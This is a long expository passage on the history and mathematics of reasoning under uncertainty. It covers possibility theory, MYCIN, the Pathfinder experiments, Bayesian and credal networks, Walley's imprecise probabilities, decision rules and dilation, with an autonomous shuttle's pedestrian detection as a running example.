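Zadeh proposed another measure in 1978, and Dubois and Prade developed it into possibility theory. Every event gets a possibility between 0 and 1, and the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two:

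Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

A second number, the necessity of A, is 1 − Π(not A). Possibility suits evidence that comes as nested ranges, each wider than the last. Suppose engineers assign a mass of 0.7 to a pedestrian's speed being between 1 and 2 metres per second, and 0.3 to the wider range from 0 to 3. Speeds above 2 and speeds below 1 each have a plausibility of 0.3, and the plausibility of one or the other is also 0.3. Plausibility follows the max rule whenever the sets that carry mass are nested.

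The max rule works poorly for hazards that accumulate. A machine with ten ways of failing, each with possibility 0.1, has the same 0.1 possibility of failure as a machine with only one, whereas the probabilities of separate failures would add up.

Fuzzy sets represent vague words, though they are often confused with methods for representing uncertainty. Membership in a fuzzy set comes in degrees. A man who is 1.80 metres tall might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.6, even though we know his height exactly. Fuzzy logic gives "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees. This is reasonable for vague words, since someone of middling height may be both tall and not tall to degree 0.5. The rule fails for uncertain events. If rain and no rain each get 0.5, it also gives 0.5 to "it will rain and it will not rain", which is impossible and should get zero.

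MYCIN also combined a rule's conditions by taking the minimum. *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013) measured the resulting errors against the probability distribution that fits the new evidence while departing as little as possible from the old distribution. In one test, where evidence of strength 0.8 supported one condition and equally strong evidence opposed the other, MYCIN gave −0.8 for the pair and the standard gave about −0.5. The minimum depends on only one piece of evidence, so the favourable evidence had no effect on MYCIN's result.

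The builders of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, considered fuzzy methods and quickly dropped them. Heckerman and colleagues report that one expert called a type of cell "rare" when a four-square-centimetre section contained one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. The team asked its four experts to agree on a definition for each term. In most cases they did so after some argument, which left no vague terms for fuzzy methods to model.

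### The Pathfinder experiment

The Pathfinder team had reason to doubt the claim, made by some researchers at the early uncertainty workshops, that the choice of method hardly mattered in large practical systems. They had built a version of Pathfinder on ideas from Dempster–Shafer theory, and their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, was satisfied with it. They then switched to simple Bayes without telling him, and after a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

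*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) reports the formal test that followed in 1988. The program covered 51 lymph-node diseases. Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and entered the features she saw. Heckerman then used three methods to calculate how likely each disease was, all from the same probability assessments supplied by Nathwani. One was simple Bayes, another multiplied likelihood ratios, much as MYCIN did in effect, and the third was what Heckerman called a "naive Dempster–Shafer method".

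Nathwani read the same lists of features and wrote down his own probabilities, then revised them after seeing the three sets of results in random order. He had also judged how bad it would be for a patient to have each disease and receive each wrong diagnosis. The gold standard for each case was the diagnosis with the best expected result for the patient, given these judgments and his revised probabilities. Heckerman measured the expected harm of choosing a different diagnosis in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. He removed two cases in which Nathwani had found the features confusing and simple Bayes had given every disease a probability of zero.

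| Method | Gold-standard diagnoses out of 24 | Average loss in micromorts | Nathwani's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Likelihood ratios (MYCIN type) | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The difference between simple Bayes and the naive method was statistically significant (p = 0.004, permutation test) and amounted to nearly 10,000 micromorts, or about one extra chance in 100 of dying. Removing the two cases helped simple Bayes, because it had failed completely on both. But counting them as failures for simple Bayes and successes for the naive method still gives a score of 17 to 14.

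The experiment clearly refutes the claim that the choice of method makes no difference, but it is much weaker evidence against Dempster–Shafer theory. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields. A single expert, Nathwani, supplied the knowledge, the gold standard and the costs, so the test measured how well each method reproduced his judgement, not how often it identified the patient's actual disease.

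The losing method also left out most of what makes the theory distinctive. It treated each disease separately. For each observation, it gave the disease a mass equal to its probability given that observation alone and left the rest uncommitted. This counted the prior probability again with every observation. If a disease starts at 5% and 20 observations have no bearing on it, each contributes a mass of 0.05, and together they raise the belief to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Evidence against a disease had no effect, because a mass of zero leaves the belief unchanged. Heckerman suspected that this second fault was the more serious. A mass function over all 51 diseases could have put weight on the set of diseases that an observation leaves open, as in the example of the sensors, the dog and the bin.

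A simpler version of the theory did reasonably well in a different test. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) trained 60 volunteers from an aerospace company to tell from temperature and pressure whether an imaginary machine was faulty. A fault was likely only when both readings were high. Each volunteer then built a small expert system using one of six methods, with ten people assigned to each. When the two readings agreed, systems of every kind were right 84% to 93% of the time. When one was high and the other normal, average accuracy was 74% for a simplified probability method, 60% for Dempster–Shafer, 31% for MYCIN's method and 26% for that of PROSPECTOR, another expert system of the 1970s.

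Vaughan and colleagues traced the poor results to the numbers that people supplied. Volunteers who used these two methods greatly overstated the strength of a single high reading, although during training they had been no more likely than the others to suspect a fault in such cases. A departure from probability can't explain the results, because PROSPECTOR's method was itself based on Bayes' rule.

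### Bayesian networks

In five of the 24 Pathfinder cases, Nathwani preferred the MYCIN-type results to those of simple Bayes. Heckerman's explanation was that simple Bayes had counted related features as separate pieces of evidence, which made its results overconfident. A Bayesian network, or belief network, can represent such relations. Pearl developed these networks during the 1980s and described them in a 1988 book. Each variable is a point in a graph, with arrows running to it from the variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values those influences can take. To find the probability that all the variables have a given set of values, one multiplies the matching entries from the tables.

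An example from Heckerman and colleagues shows why the arrows matter. MYCIN's approach allows a rule such as "if peritonitis then appendicitis, 0.7", which raises belief in appendicitis whenever a patient has peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining. But if the patient also has vaginal bleeding, that points to a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which would explain the peritonitis by itself and make appendicitis less likely. No fixed strength for the rule can be right both with and without the bleeding.

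In a network, arrows run from appendicitis and ruptured pregnancy to peritonitis, and from ruptured pregnancy to bleeding. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 possible combinations, so a full description takes 15 numbers. The network takes eight: one for each of the two causes, four for peritonitis (one for each combination of causes) and two for bleeding. Suppose 10% of women with severe abdominal pain have appendicitis and, independently, 2% have a ruptured pregnancy. The remaining six numbers appear in the third and fourth columns, where each bleeding number appears twice.

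| Appendicitis, ruptured pregnancy | Share of patients | Chance of peritonitis | Chance of bleeding | Share with peritonitis | Share with both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00120 | 0.00096 |
| yes, no | 0.098 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.03920 | 0.00157 |
| no, yes | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.00720 | 0.00576 |
| no, no | 0.882 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00882 | 0.00035 |

We find the probability of appendicitis by dividing the sum of the first two rows by the sum of all four. With peritonitis alone, it is 0.0404/0.0564, or 72%. With bleeding as well, it falls to 0.0025/0.0086, or 29%, without anyone having to write a rule for the change.

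The saving grows quickly with size. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, but if none has more than three direct influences, the network needs at most 240 numbers. The arrows usually run from cause to effect, which makes the numbers easier for experts to estimate. Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease, because the second judgment depends on how common every other cause is. Bayes' rule can then be used to calculate the probability of the disease given the symptom.

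Even with small tables, a program might still have to add up a billion combinations. Pearl avoided this by passing messages between neighbouring variables, which gives exact answers when no two variables are connected by more than one path. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter extended exact calculation to other networks. Their method groups variables into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and passes messages along it. Computing time depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster, so the calculation can still be too slow for networks with many interlocking influences.

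Pathfinder was a practical answer to the objection that probability needs too many numbers. Its network contained 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to assess only 13,736, from which the program calculated the rest (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991, *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*). The knowledge base took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the simple Bayes version. In a blind comparison on 53 cases, Nathwani rated the network's results about one point higher out of ten. Shortliffe also changed his mind. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. Heckerman and colleagues also gave theoretical arguments for returning to probability, including the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem.

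Internal medicine was harder because patients often have several diseases at once. In the 1993 paper *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, Heckerman and Shwe (2013) tested a network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. An assumption called noisy-OR kept its tables small. Under this assumption, each disease has its own independent chance of causing a finding, and the finding is absent only if every cause fails to produce it. A finding with ten possible causes then needs 11 numbers, including one for causes outside the model, instead of the 1,024 in a full table.

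On 20 difficult published cases, the noisy-OR network came closer to the diagnoses established at autopsy than simple Bayes or a MYCIN-type method did. In one case the MYCIN-type method gave 43 of the 50 leading diseases a probability above one half, while the network did so for five. But exact calculation was infeasible, and the network took up to three hours to compute each approximate answer. In three cases it ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th.

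Each entry in these networks was still a single number from an expert, and some entries were wrong. When Nathwani supplied the probabilities for the first version of Pathfinder, he gave certain clusters of cells a probability of zero in most of the diseases. While testing the program, he saw small numbers of these clusters in diseases where he had ruled them out, and he spent the next year looking for them in his daily work before revising the figures. The program had stored these zeros, which he had never properly checked, in the same form as zeros he had good reason to trust.

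## Sets of probabilities become a working theory, 1991–2009

In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which gave the field its name. Under his theory, experts such as Nathwani need to state only the judgments they can defend, and its rules determine what follows from them.

Smith had allowed a person to have different prices for buying and selling a bet on an event. Walley extended this idea to gambles, which are rewards whose size depends on an uncertain outcome. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices between the two, the person makes no commitment to buy or sell. The lower probability of an event is the lower prevision of a gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

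De Finetti regarded an interval as an unfinished measurement of a single opinion. Walley accepts that people can often bring their two prices closer together, but sees no reason why the prices must meet. Similarly, historians can narrow the dates of Aristotle's life from the range 400 to 300 BC, but never to a single moment, because he lived for many years.

### Prices and what they imply

Lecture notes from NC State University (2022) use the example of a bag of blue, green and red balls, from which someone will draw one ball. A person is willing to pay up to 5 for gamble f and up to 4 for gamble g, but has not priced gamble h.

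| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| f pays | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| g pays | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| h pays | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain from a fifth of g, bought for 0.80 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gain from h, bought for 2.80 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Walley's minimum requirement is that a person's prices avoid a sure loss. Someone who would pay 5 for f and 4 for g meets it, but someone who would pay 6 and 5 does not, because they would spend 11 on two gambles that together never pay more than 10.

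Those two prices also imply one for h. A person who would pay 4 for g should be willing to pay 0.80 for a fifth of it. The last two rows of the table show that buying h for 2.80 is at least as good whichever ball comes out, so they should accept that too. Walley called this way of deriving new prices natural extension. In general, the implied lower prevision of h is the largest μ for which some λ₁ and λ₂, neither of them negative, satisfy

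h − μ ≥ λ₁(f − 5) + λ₂(g − 4) for every outcome

Here the solution is λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 1/5 and μ = 2.8. The problem is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves even large ones quickly.

We can check the answer with probabilities. The person's prices are compatible with every distribution that gives f an expected value of at least 5 and g at least 4. These distributions form a credal set with four corners, where h has expected values of 3, 2.8, 2.89 and 3. The lowest, 2.8, comes from the distribution with no blue balls, 20% green and 80% red.

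Walley's stronger requirement is coherence. Suppose the person says they would pay at most 2.50 for h, when their other prices already commit them to paying up to 2.80. Nobody can exploit this to cause them a sure loss, but their prices are incoherent. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, describe incoherence as stating a lower price than one's other commitments imply. Natural extension corrects the 2.50 to 2.80.

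A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* shows that a person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. Walley therefore gave credal sets the kind of justification that the Dutch book argument had given single probabilities, without assuming that people must buy and sell at the same price.

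People can also supply judgments that contain no numbers. In an example that Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, uses, someone thinks that a football team is at least as likely not to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The distributions that fit these judgments form a triangle with these corners:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Chance of a win if the team did not lose |
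|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second corner | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Third corner | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The probability of a win is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2. A Bayesian who wants a single distribution has to add something to the three judgments. Maximum entropy, a popular method, gives the most even distribution available, which is the third corner. It would have given the same distribution if the person had expressed no opinion at all.

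### Updating a set

We update the football set by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, as with the shuttle's alarm. If a set has corners, we only need to condition the corners. For someone who learns that the team did not lose, the probability of a win is now between 1/2 and 2/3 (last column of the table).

Recording only the intervals for each result would give a worse answer. The intervals also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which contradict the second judgment by making a draw more likely than a win. Conditioning this distribution on there being no loss gives a win a probability of only 2/5. Walley used such cases to argue that a program should store lower previsions or the full set of distributions, because intervals for events can lose information that later matters.

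The rule also has a justification in terms of bets. If the parties to a bet on a win, at price c, call it off when the team loses, the new lower probability is the value of c at which the bet's lower prevision is zero. At c = 1/2, the bet gains 1/2 on a win, loses 1/2 on a draw and breaks even on a loss, so its expected value is 0, 1/8 and 0 at the three corners.

This equation has a unique solution only if the observed event had a lower probability above zero. Suppose two coin tosses are each fair but may depend on each other in any way. The lower probability that they match is zero, since the second coin may always land opposite to the first. If they do match, any lower probability from 0 to 1/2 for two heads satisfies the equation. Precise probability has the same difficulty with events of probability zero, but the problem is more common here because a lower probability of zero means only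 that no evidence yet supports the event, as is the case for many kinds of accident. Walley addressed this by recording directly which gambles a person finds desirable, which can settle cases that prices leave open. Critics have focused instead on dilation, in which updating on new evidence widens an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### Learning from test results

The football judgments define a starting set, but the shuttle's engineers have only counts of successes and failures. Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a method for such cases in 1996, the imprecise Dirichlet model. A common Bayesian way to express a prior opinion about the detector is to imagine s earlier trials, of which a share t were successes. (For two outcomes, the resulting distribution is called a Beta distribution, and for more it is called a Dirichlet distribution.) After h successes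 in n real trials, the probability of success on the next one is

(h + s × t) / (n + s)

Walley fixed s and let t take every value between 0 and 1. The lower probability then treats all the imaginary trials as failures, and the upper probability treats them all as successes:

lower = h / (n + s), upper = (h + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, nine successes in ten trials give a range from 9/12 to 11/12, or 0.75 to 0.917. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the range is 0.898 to 0.900. Before any trials, the range is 0 to 1.

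The uniform prior, with s = 2 and t = 1/2, is one member of this set, and the 83% and 90% it gave earlier are the midpoints of the two ranges. A Bayesian with this prior can also show that the large test is more informative, because the middle 95% of the distribution for the detector's true success rate narrows from 59–98% after ten scenes to 88–92% after 1,000. Walley's interval adds a measure of how much the answer depends on the choice of prior. This dependence is considerable after ten scenes and negligible after 1,000.

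The true success rate could easily be 88.5%, so 0.898 and 0.900 are not limits on it. An inspector can calculate a lower limit for every prior in the set. After ten scenes, there is a 95% probability that the true rate exceeds 53% under the most pessimistic prior, 64% under the uniform prior and 76% under the most optimistic one. After 1,000 scenes, the limit is about 88% under all three priors.

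Another advantage of the model is that its probabilities do not depend on how many categories the outcomes are divided into. Walley's standard example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours, from which six draws include one red. A uniform prior puts the chance of red on the next draw at 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but at 2/9 if they are red, blue and green. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives 1/8 to 3/8 in both cases, because s stays the same when the number of categories changes.

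No evidence determines s, however. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), and a comparison with other methods by Bernard supports 2. But *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that s = 2 makes the model learn too fast when a type of failure has not yet occurred. For example, 18 trials without a fault would lower an estimated fault rate from 1% to 0.1%, even though a fault with a true rate of 1% has about a five-in-six chance of not appearing in 18 trials.

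The model also works only if the records are known to be free of errors. Its most pessimistic priors put almost all their weight on a detector that never works, a possibility that a single genuine success rules out. If every recorded success might be a labelling error, however unlikely, no number of records can rule out that possibility, and the interval stays at 0 to 1. Engineers whose labels may be wrong therefore need another reason to exclude the extreme priors.

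The engineers can put the ranges from the test directly into Bayes' rule. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) prove that the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence rises with its prior probability and the detection rate, and falls as the false-alarm rate rises. The extreme values of the inputs therefore give exact limits. If a person is in the shuttle's path in 1% to 5% of scenes, the detection rate is 0.75 to 0.917 and the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, the probability that a person is in the path after an alarm is 13% to 49%. A fixed detection rate of 90% gave 15% to 49%, so the small size of the test makes little difference here. If the engineers knew only that the false-alarm rate was between 2% and 8%, the range would be 9% to 71%. Testing on empty roads, which measures the false-alarm rate,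 would then narrow the range more than filming more pedestrians.

### How the formalisms fit together

Several methods that competed in the 1980s describe special kinds of credal set. In Dempster–Shafer theory, each way of dividing the masses among the members of their sets produces a probability distribution, and all these distributions form a credal set. An event's belief and plausibility are its lower and upper probabilities in that credal set. In the thermal camera example, a bin can receive anything from none to all of the 0.4 assigned to the full set.

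Possibility measures are the belief functions whose masses lie on nested sets. Another special kind of belief function is the probability box, or p-box, which engineers use for quantities such as distances. A p-box consists of two curves, which give a lower and an upper limit on the chance that the quantity is no more than x. Suppose a coarse sensor records four of the shuttle's stopping distances as 8–10, 9–11, 10–12 and 11–14 metres, and each interval gets a mass of 1/4. The shuttle certainly stopped within 10.5 metres in one test and may have done so in three, so at 10.5 metres the lower curve is at 1/4 and the upper curve is at 3/4. The slope of the curves reflects variation between stops, and the gap between them reflects the sensor's imprecision.

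Some credal sets are not belief functions. Any belief function satisfies

Bel(A or B) + Bel(A and B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B)

because the mass that supports A and the mass that supports B both support "A or B", and any mass counted twice supports "A and B" as well. Now let A and B be misses by the shuttle's camera and thermal sensor, each with probability 0.1 and with an unknown connection between them. The lower probability that at least one misses is 0.1, in case they always fail together. The lower probability that both miss is 0, in case they never do. The left side is then 0.1 and the right side is 0.2. Walley makes the same point with the two coin tosses, and reports that most of the models he met in applications failed this condition.

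This nesting applies to descriptions of uncertainty but not to the rules for updating them. In the three prisoners puzzle, Dempster's rule gives a single number, while conditioning every distribution in the credal set gives a range. An engineer can therefore choose a p-box or a belief function because it is easier to work with, but still has to justify the rule for combining it with other evidence.

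### Credal networks and classifiers

A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables may contain sets of probabilities. Suppose the doctors in the earlier abdominal pain example can say only that 5% to 15% of patients have appendicitis, instead of exactly 10%, and that 1% to 4% have a ruptured pregnancy, instead of 2%. Each choice of numbers from these ranges defines an ordinary Bayesian network. The strong extension is the smallest convex set that contains the joint distributions of all these networks. The lowest and highest probabilities in this set come from the ends of the ranges, so we need to compare only four networks. For a patient with both peritonitis and bleeding, the probability of appendicitis is between 12% and 50%, compared with 29% using the single numbers.

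The strong extension assumes that the usual independence relations hold in each of these networks. Walley preferred a weaker definition, under which learning about one variable doesn't change a person's prices for bets on the other. His definition allows more joint distributions, so it can give wider ranges.

The number of networks to compare doubles with each uncertain entry. If all eight entries in this example were ranges, there would be 256 networks, and 50 such entries would give about a quadrillion. In 1998 Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon found a fast exact method for networks in which every variable has two values and no two variables are connected by more than one path. With more than two values per variable, the problem is NP-hard even for networks of that shape, which Pearl's message passing handles easily when the probabilities are precise. No known method is therefore fast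 in every case, and larger credal networks usually need approximations. A safety argument that relies on an approximation needs to establish whether it makes the range too wide, which is merely cautious, or too narrow.

Zaffalon's naive credal classifier keeps the structure of simple Bayes and learns its probabilities with the imprecise Dirichlet model. It rejects a class only if some other class is more probable under every prior in the set, and it returns all the classes that remain. With a single feature and s = 2, it rejects a class only if another class leads by more than two cases. If the shuttle's records contain five children and two large dogs with the current reading, the classifier returns "child". If they contain three children and two dogs, it returns both. Simple Bayes with a uniform prior would tend to answer "child" in both cases. In 2003 Zaffalon, Keith Wesnes and Orlando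 Petrini applied the method to the diagnosis of dementia from incomplete cognitive test data.

This classifier can return a single class even when the case is unclear. If the records contained 3,000 children and 2,990 dogs, it would return only "child", because a lead of ten records is enough, although the probability of a child would be barely above one half. The classifier returns several classes when it has too little data (epistemic uncertainty), but this can miss a large amount of aleatoric uncertainty. To decide whether to brake, the shuttle also needs the probabilities and the consequences of braking and of not braking.

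### Choosing an action

Suppose the probability of a pedestrian ahead is between 0.01 and 0.20. Braking has a loss of 5 whether or not anyone is there, and a collision has a loss of 100. The expected loss from driving on is then between 1 and 20, and it is lower than the loss from braking only if the probability is below 0.05.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for such choices. The worst-case rule, also called Γ-maximin, selects the option with the best result under the least favourable distribution in the set. Braking costs 5 at worst and driving on costs 20, so the shuttle brakes. The other three rules can leave several options open:

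- Interval dominance rejects an option if even its lowest expected cost is above the highest expected cost of some other option.
- Maximality rejects an option if some other single option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility rejects an option unless it has the lowest expected cost under at least one distribution in the set.

None of these three rejects either option here, because the range from 1 to 20 includes 5, so which option is cheaper depends on the probability. Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options.

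The differences are clearer with two more options. The shuttle could slow down, which adds a loss of 3 for the delay and halves the loss from a collision to 50. Or it could speed up, which saves 0.5 if the road is empty and doubles the loss from a collision to 200.

| Option | Expected cost at 0.01 | Expected cost at 0.20 | Worst case | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
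| Drive on | 1.0 | 20.0 | rejected | open | open | open |
| Brake | 5.0 | 5.0 | chosen | open | open | open |
| Slow down | 3.5 | 13.0 | rejected | open | open | rejected |
| Speed up | 1.5 | 39.6 | rejected | open | rejected | rejected |

Speeding up has a higher expected loss than driving on at every probability in the range, so maximality rejects it. Interval dominance does not reject it, because it compares the best case for one option with the worst case for another, although both depend on the same unknown probability. Interval dominance is faster, however, requiring 2n linear programmes for n options while maximality requires n² − n, so Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a first filter.

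Slowing down is harder to judge. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, driving on has a lower expected cost than slowing down when p is below 0.06, and braking has a lower one when p is above 0.04. At least one of them is therefore always better than slowing down, but neither is better throughout the range. The argument for rejecting slowing down is that its expected cost, 3 + 50p, is always 0.5 more than that of tossing a coin between driving on and braking, 2.5 + 50p. The calculation is correct, but it would be hard to persuade an inspector to approve a shuttle that chooses between actions at random. If randomising is not acceptable, the case against slowing down is much weaker.

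The worst-case rule can select an option that E-admissibility rejects. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and one of six options is a certain gain of 2.35. The worst-case rule selects the certain gain, although at every probability in the range, some other option has a higher expected value.

The worst-case rule is useful for a machine that must act at once because it nearly always gives one answer, even when nothing is known. With a vacuous probability range, from 0 to 1, driving on could lead to a loss of 100, so the shuttle would always brake. The other rules leave more options open when there is less evidence. This shows the engineers that the evidence does not settle the choice, but the software then needs a further rule to pick one option.

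How soon a cautious shuttle starts moving depends on how quickly its probability range narrows. Suppose the range comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model and none of the n comparable scenes on record contains a person. With s = 2, the upper probability is 2/(n + 2), which drops below the 0.05 threshold after 39 scenes. With s = 1, it does so after 20. The engineers cannot determine from the records which value of s to use.

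## Objections to sets of probabilities and the replies, 1993–2026

The shuttle's probability range narrowed as clear scenes accumulated, which is what most people expect of evidence. In 1993 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation, in which the range widens whatever the result of an observation.

### Dilation

The philosopher Roger White made dilation famous in 2010 with a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone knows whether a statement X is true, but we know nothing about it. They paint over a fair coin so that we can't see which side is heads. They then write whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. They toss the coin and it lands with "X" facing up. The puzzle is what probability we should now give to heads.

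Let x be the probability that one member of the credal committee gives to X. The coin shows "X" if it lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false:

P("X" faces up) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

P(heads given "X" faces up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

If "not X" faces up instead, the probability of heads is 1 − x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, seeing either side widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1].

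White thought this was absurd, because looking at the coin seems to tell us nothing about whether it landed heads. He also appealed to the Reflection principle, under which our present opinions should match the opinions we expect to have later. We know before the toss that we will end up with the range from 0 to 1, so by this principle we should already have it, even though we know the coin is fair.

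Defenders of credal sets such as the philosopher James Joyce reply that the visible side is irrelevant only for a member with x = 1/2. For a member with x near 1, a visible "X" is strong evidence of heads, while for one with x near 0 it is strong evidence of tails. The two possible results leave us with different sets, although the intervals for heads are the same. If a member has x = 0.9, its probability of heads moves to 0.9 after seeing "X" and to 0.1 after seeing "not X". These average to its initial probability of 1/2, so each member satisfies Reflection. Topey rejects this defence in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. He argues that combining Joyce's account with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so supporters of the account must either give up Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

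Pedersen and Wheeler show in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation can occur only if the evidence leaves open how two events are related. They use the two coin tosses from the previous section, each fair but with an unknown connection. The probability of two heads is anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so once we learn that the second toss was heads, the probability that the first was heads is anywhere from 0 to 1. If we know that the tosses are independent, the probability of two heads is 1/4, and the probability that the first was heads stays at 1/2. White's puzzle seems strange because people easily assume that the visible side is independent of heads, when only X itself is.

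Dilation can also occur in engineering. Suppose, as before, that the shuttle's camera and thermal sensor each miss 10% of pedestrians and nobody knows how the misses are related. If the engineers learn that the thermal sensor missed a particular pedestrian, the probability that the camera missed the same person goes from 10% to anything from 0 to 100%. If they learn that the thermal sensor found the pedestrian, it goes to between 0 and 11%. The wider ranges are reasonable here, because both misses may have the same cause. Testing the sensors together can narrow them. If those tests showed that 1% to 3% of pedestrians are missed by both sensors, the ranges would be 10% to 30% after a thermal miss and about 8% to 10% after a thermal detection.

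Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to prevent dilation: changing the updating rule or excluding the credal sets that dilate. The philosopher Henry Kyburg changed the rule. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, his theory always selects the most precise estimate available, so it conflicts with Bayes' rule. A shuttle using such a policy could keep the camera's 10% figure even after the thermal sensor had missed someone. Excluding the sets that dilate would instead prevent engineers from stating that they do not know how the two kinds of miss are related.

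Because of dilation, an auditor also cannot use the width of a range to measure how much evidence supports it. We knew the coin was fair, so its probability of heads was exactly 1/2, yet one more observation widened that to the whole range from 0 to 1.

### When free information has a price

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with precise probabilities. After learning a result e, the person can still choose whatever they would have chosen without it, and they switch only if another action a now has a higher expected value:

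sum over all e of [P(e) × max over a of E(value of a given e)] ≥ max over a of E(value of a)

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose a buyer who follows the worst-case rule can pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if White's coin has landed heads. Before the buyer sees the coin, every committee member expects a gain of 0.10, so the buyer accepts. Afterwards, the lowest expected gain is −0.40, so the buyer declines. A buyer who foresees this would pay up to 0.10 to avoid seeing the coin.

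Bradley and Steele (2015) address this conflict in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*. They show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules, but that some rules have milder consequences than others. Under E-admissibility, a person may look at the coin and then either buy or decline. Bradley and Steele favour rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to.

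A shuttle that reapplied the worst-case rule after every sensor reading could likewise do better with one of its sensors switched off. Its designers can prevent this by choosing in advance what it will do after each possible reading. In the coin example, the plan "buy whichever side shows" keeps the expected gain of 0.10. But the machine must then follow the plan even when applying the worst-case rule to its latest range would lead to a different choice.

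### Belief inertia

Some credal sets do not respond to evidence at all. This problem, known as belief inertia, goes back at least to the philosopher Isaac Levi's work in 1980, and it follows directly from Bayes' rule. Let x be the prior probability of a hypothesis, and suppose the evidence is L times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The posterior probability is

L × x / (1 + (L − 1) × x)

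This rises continuously from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. A prior range from 0 to 1 therefore gives a posterior range from 0 to 1, however large L is. If engineers started with this vacuous range for the probability that a person is in the shuttle's path, they would still have it after 100 alarms.

One reason to use a vacuous prior is that it does not depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Walley illustrated the problem of such dependence with his bag of marbles, and Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses another case, a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If we divide the possible lengths into two equal intervals and give them equal probability, the probability that a side is at most 1 metre is 1/2. If we instead divide the possible face areas into four equal intervals and give them equal probability, the probability that a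 face is at most 1 square metre is 1/4, although these are the same boxes. A vacuous prior gives the same range of probabilities under both descriptions.

Belief inertia did not trouble Walley, because he considered a vacuous posterior the natural result of claiming complete ignorance. He also pointed out that near-vacuous priors can still give reasonable answers. Suppose the engineers start with a range from 1% to 99% and the shuttle's detector gives three independent alarms, each 18 times as likely with a person present as without. The range becomes 98.3% to almost 100%. But if the lower end starts at one in a billion, it takes eight alarms to bring the lower probability above one half. Designers who use a near-vacuous prior therefore have to justify its exact limits, because these determine how much evidence the machine needs.

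Another proposal is to remove the members of the set that gave the observed evidence a very low probability. Three alarms have a probability of about 0.73 if a person is there and about 0.0001 if not. If we drop every member whose probability for the three alarms is less than a hundredth of the highest, even a vacuous prior gives a range of 98.3% to 100% for the probability that a person is there. But the cutoff of a hundredth is arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats the proposal as unfinished.

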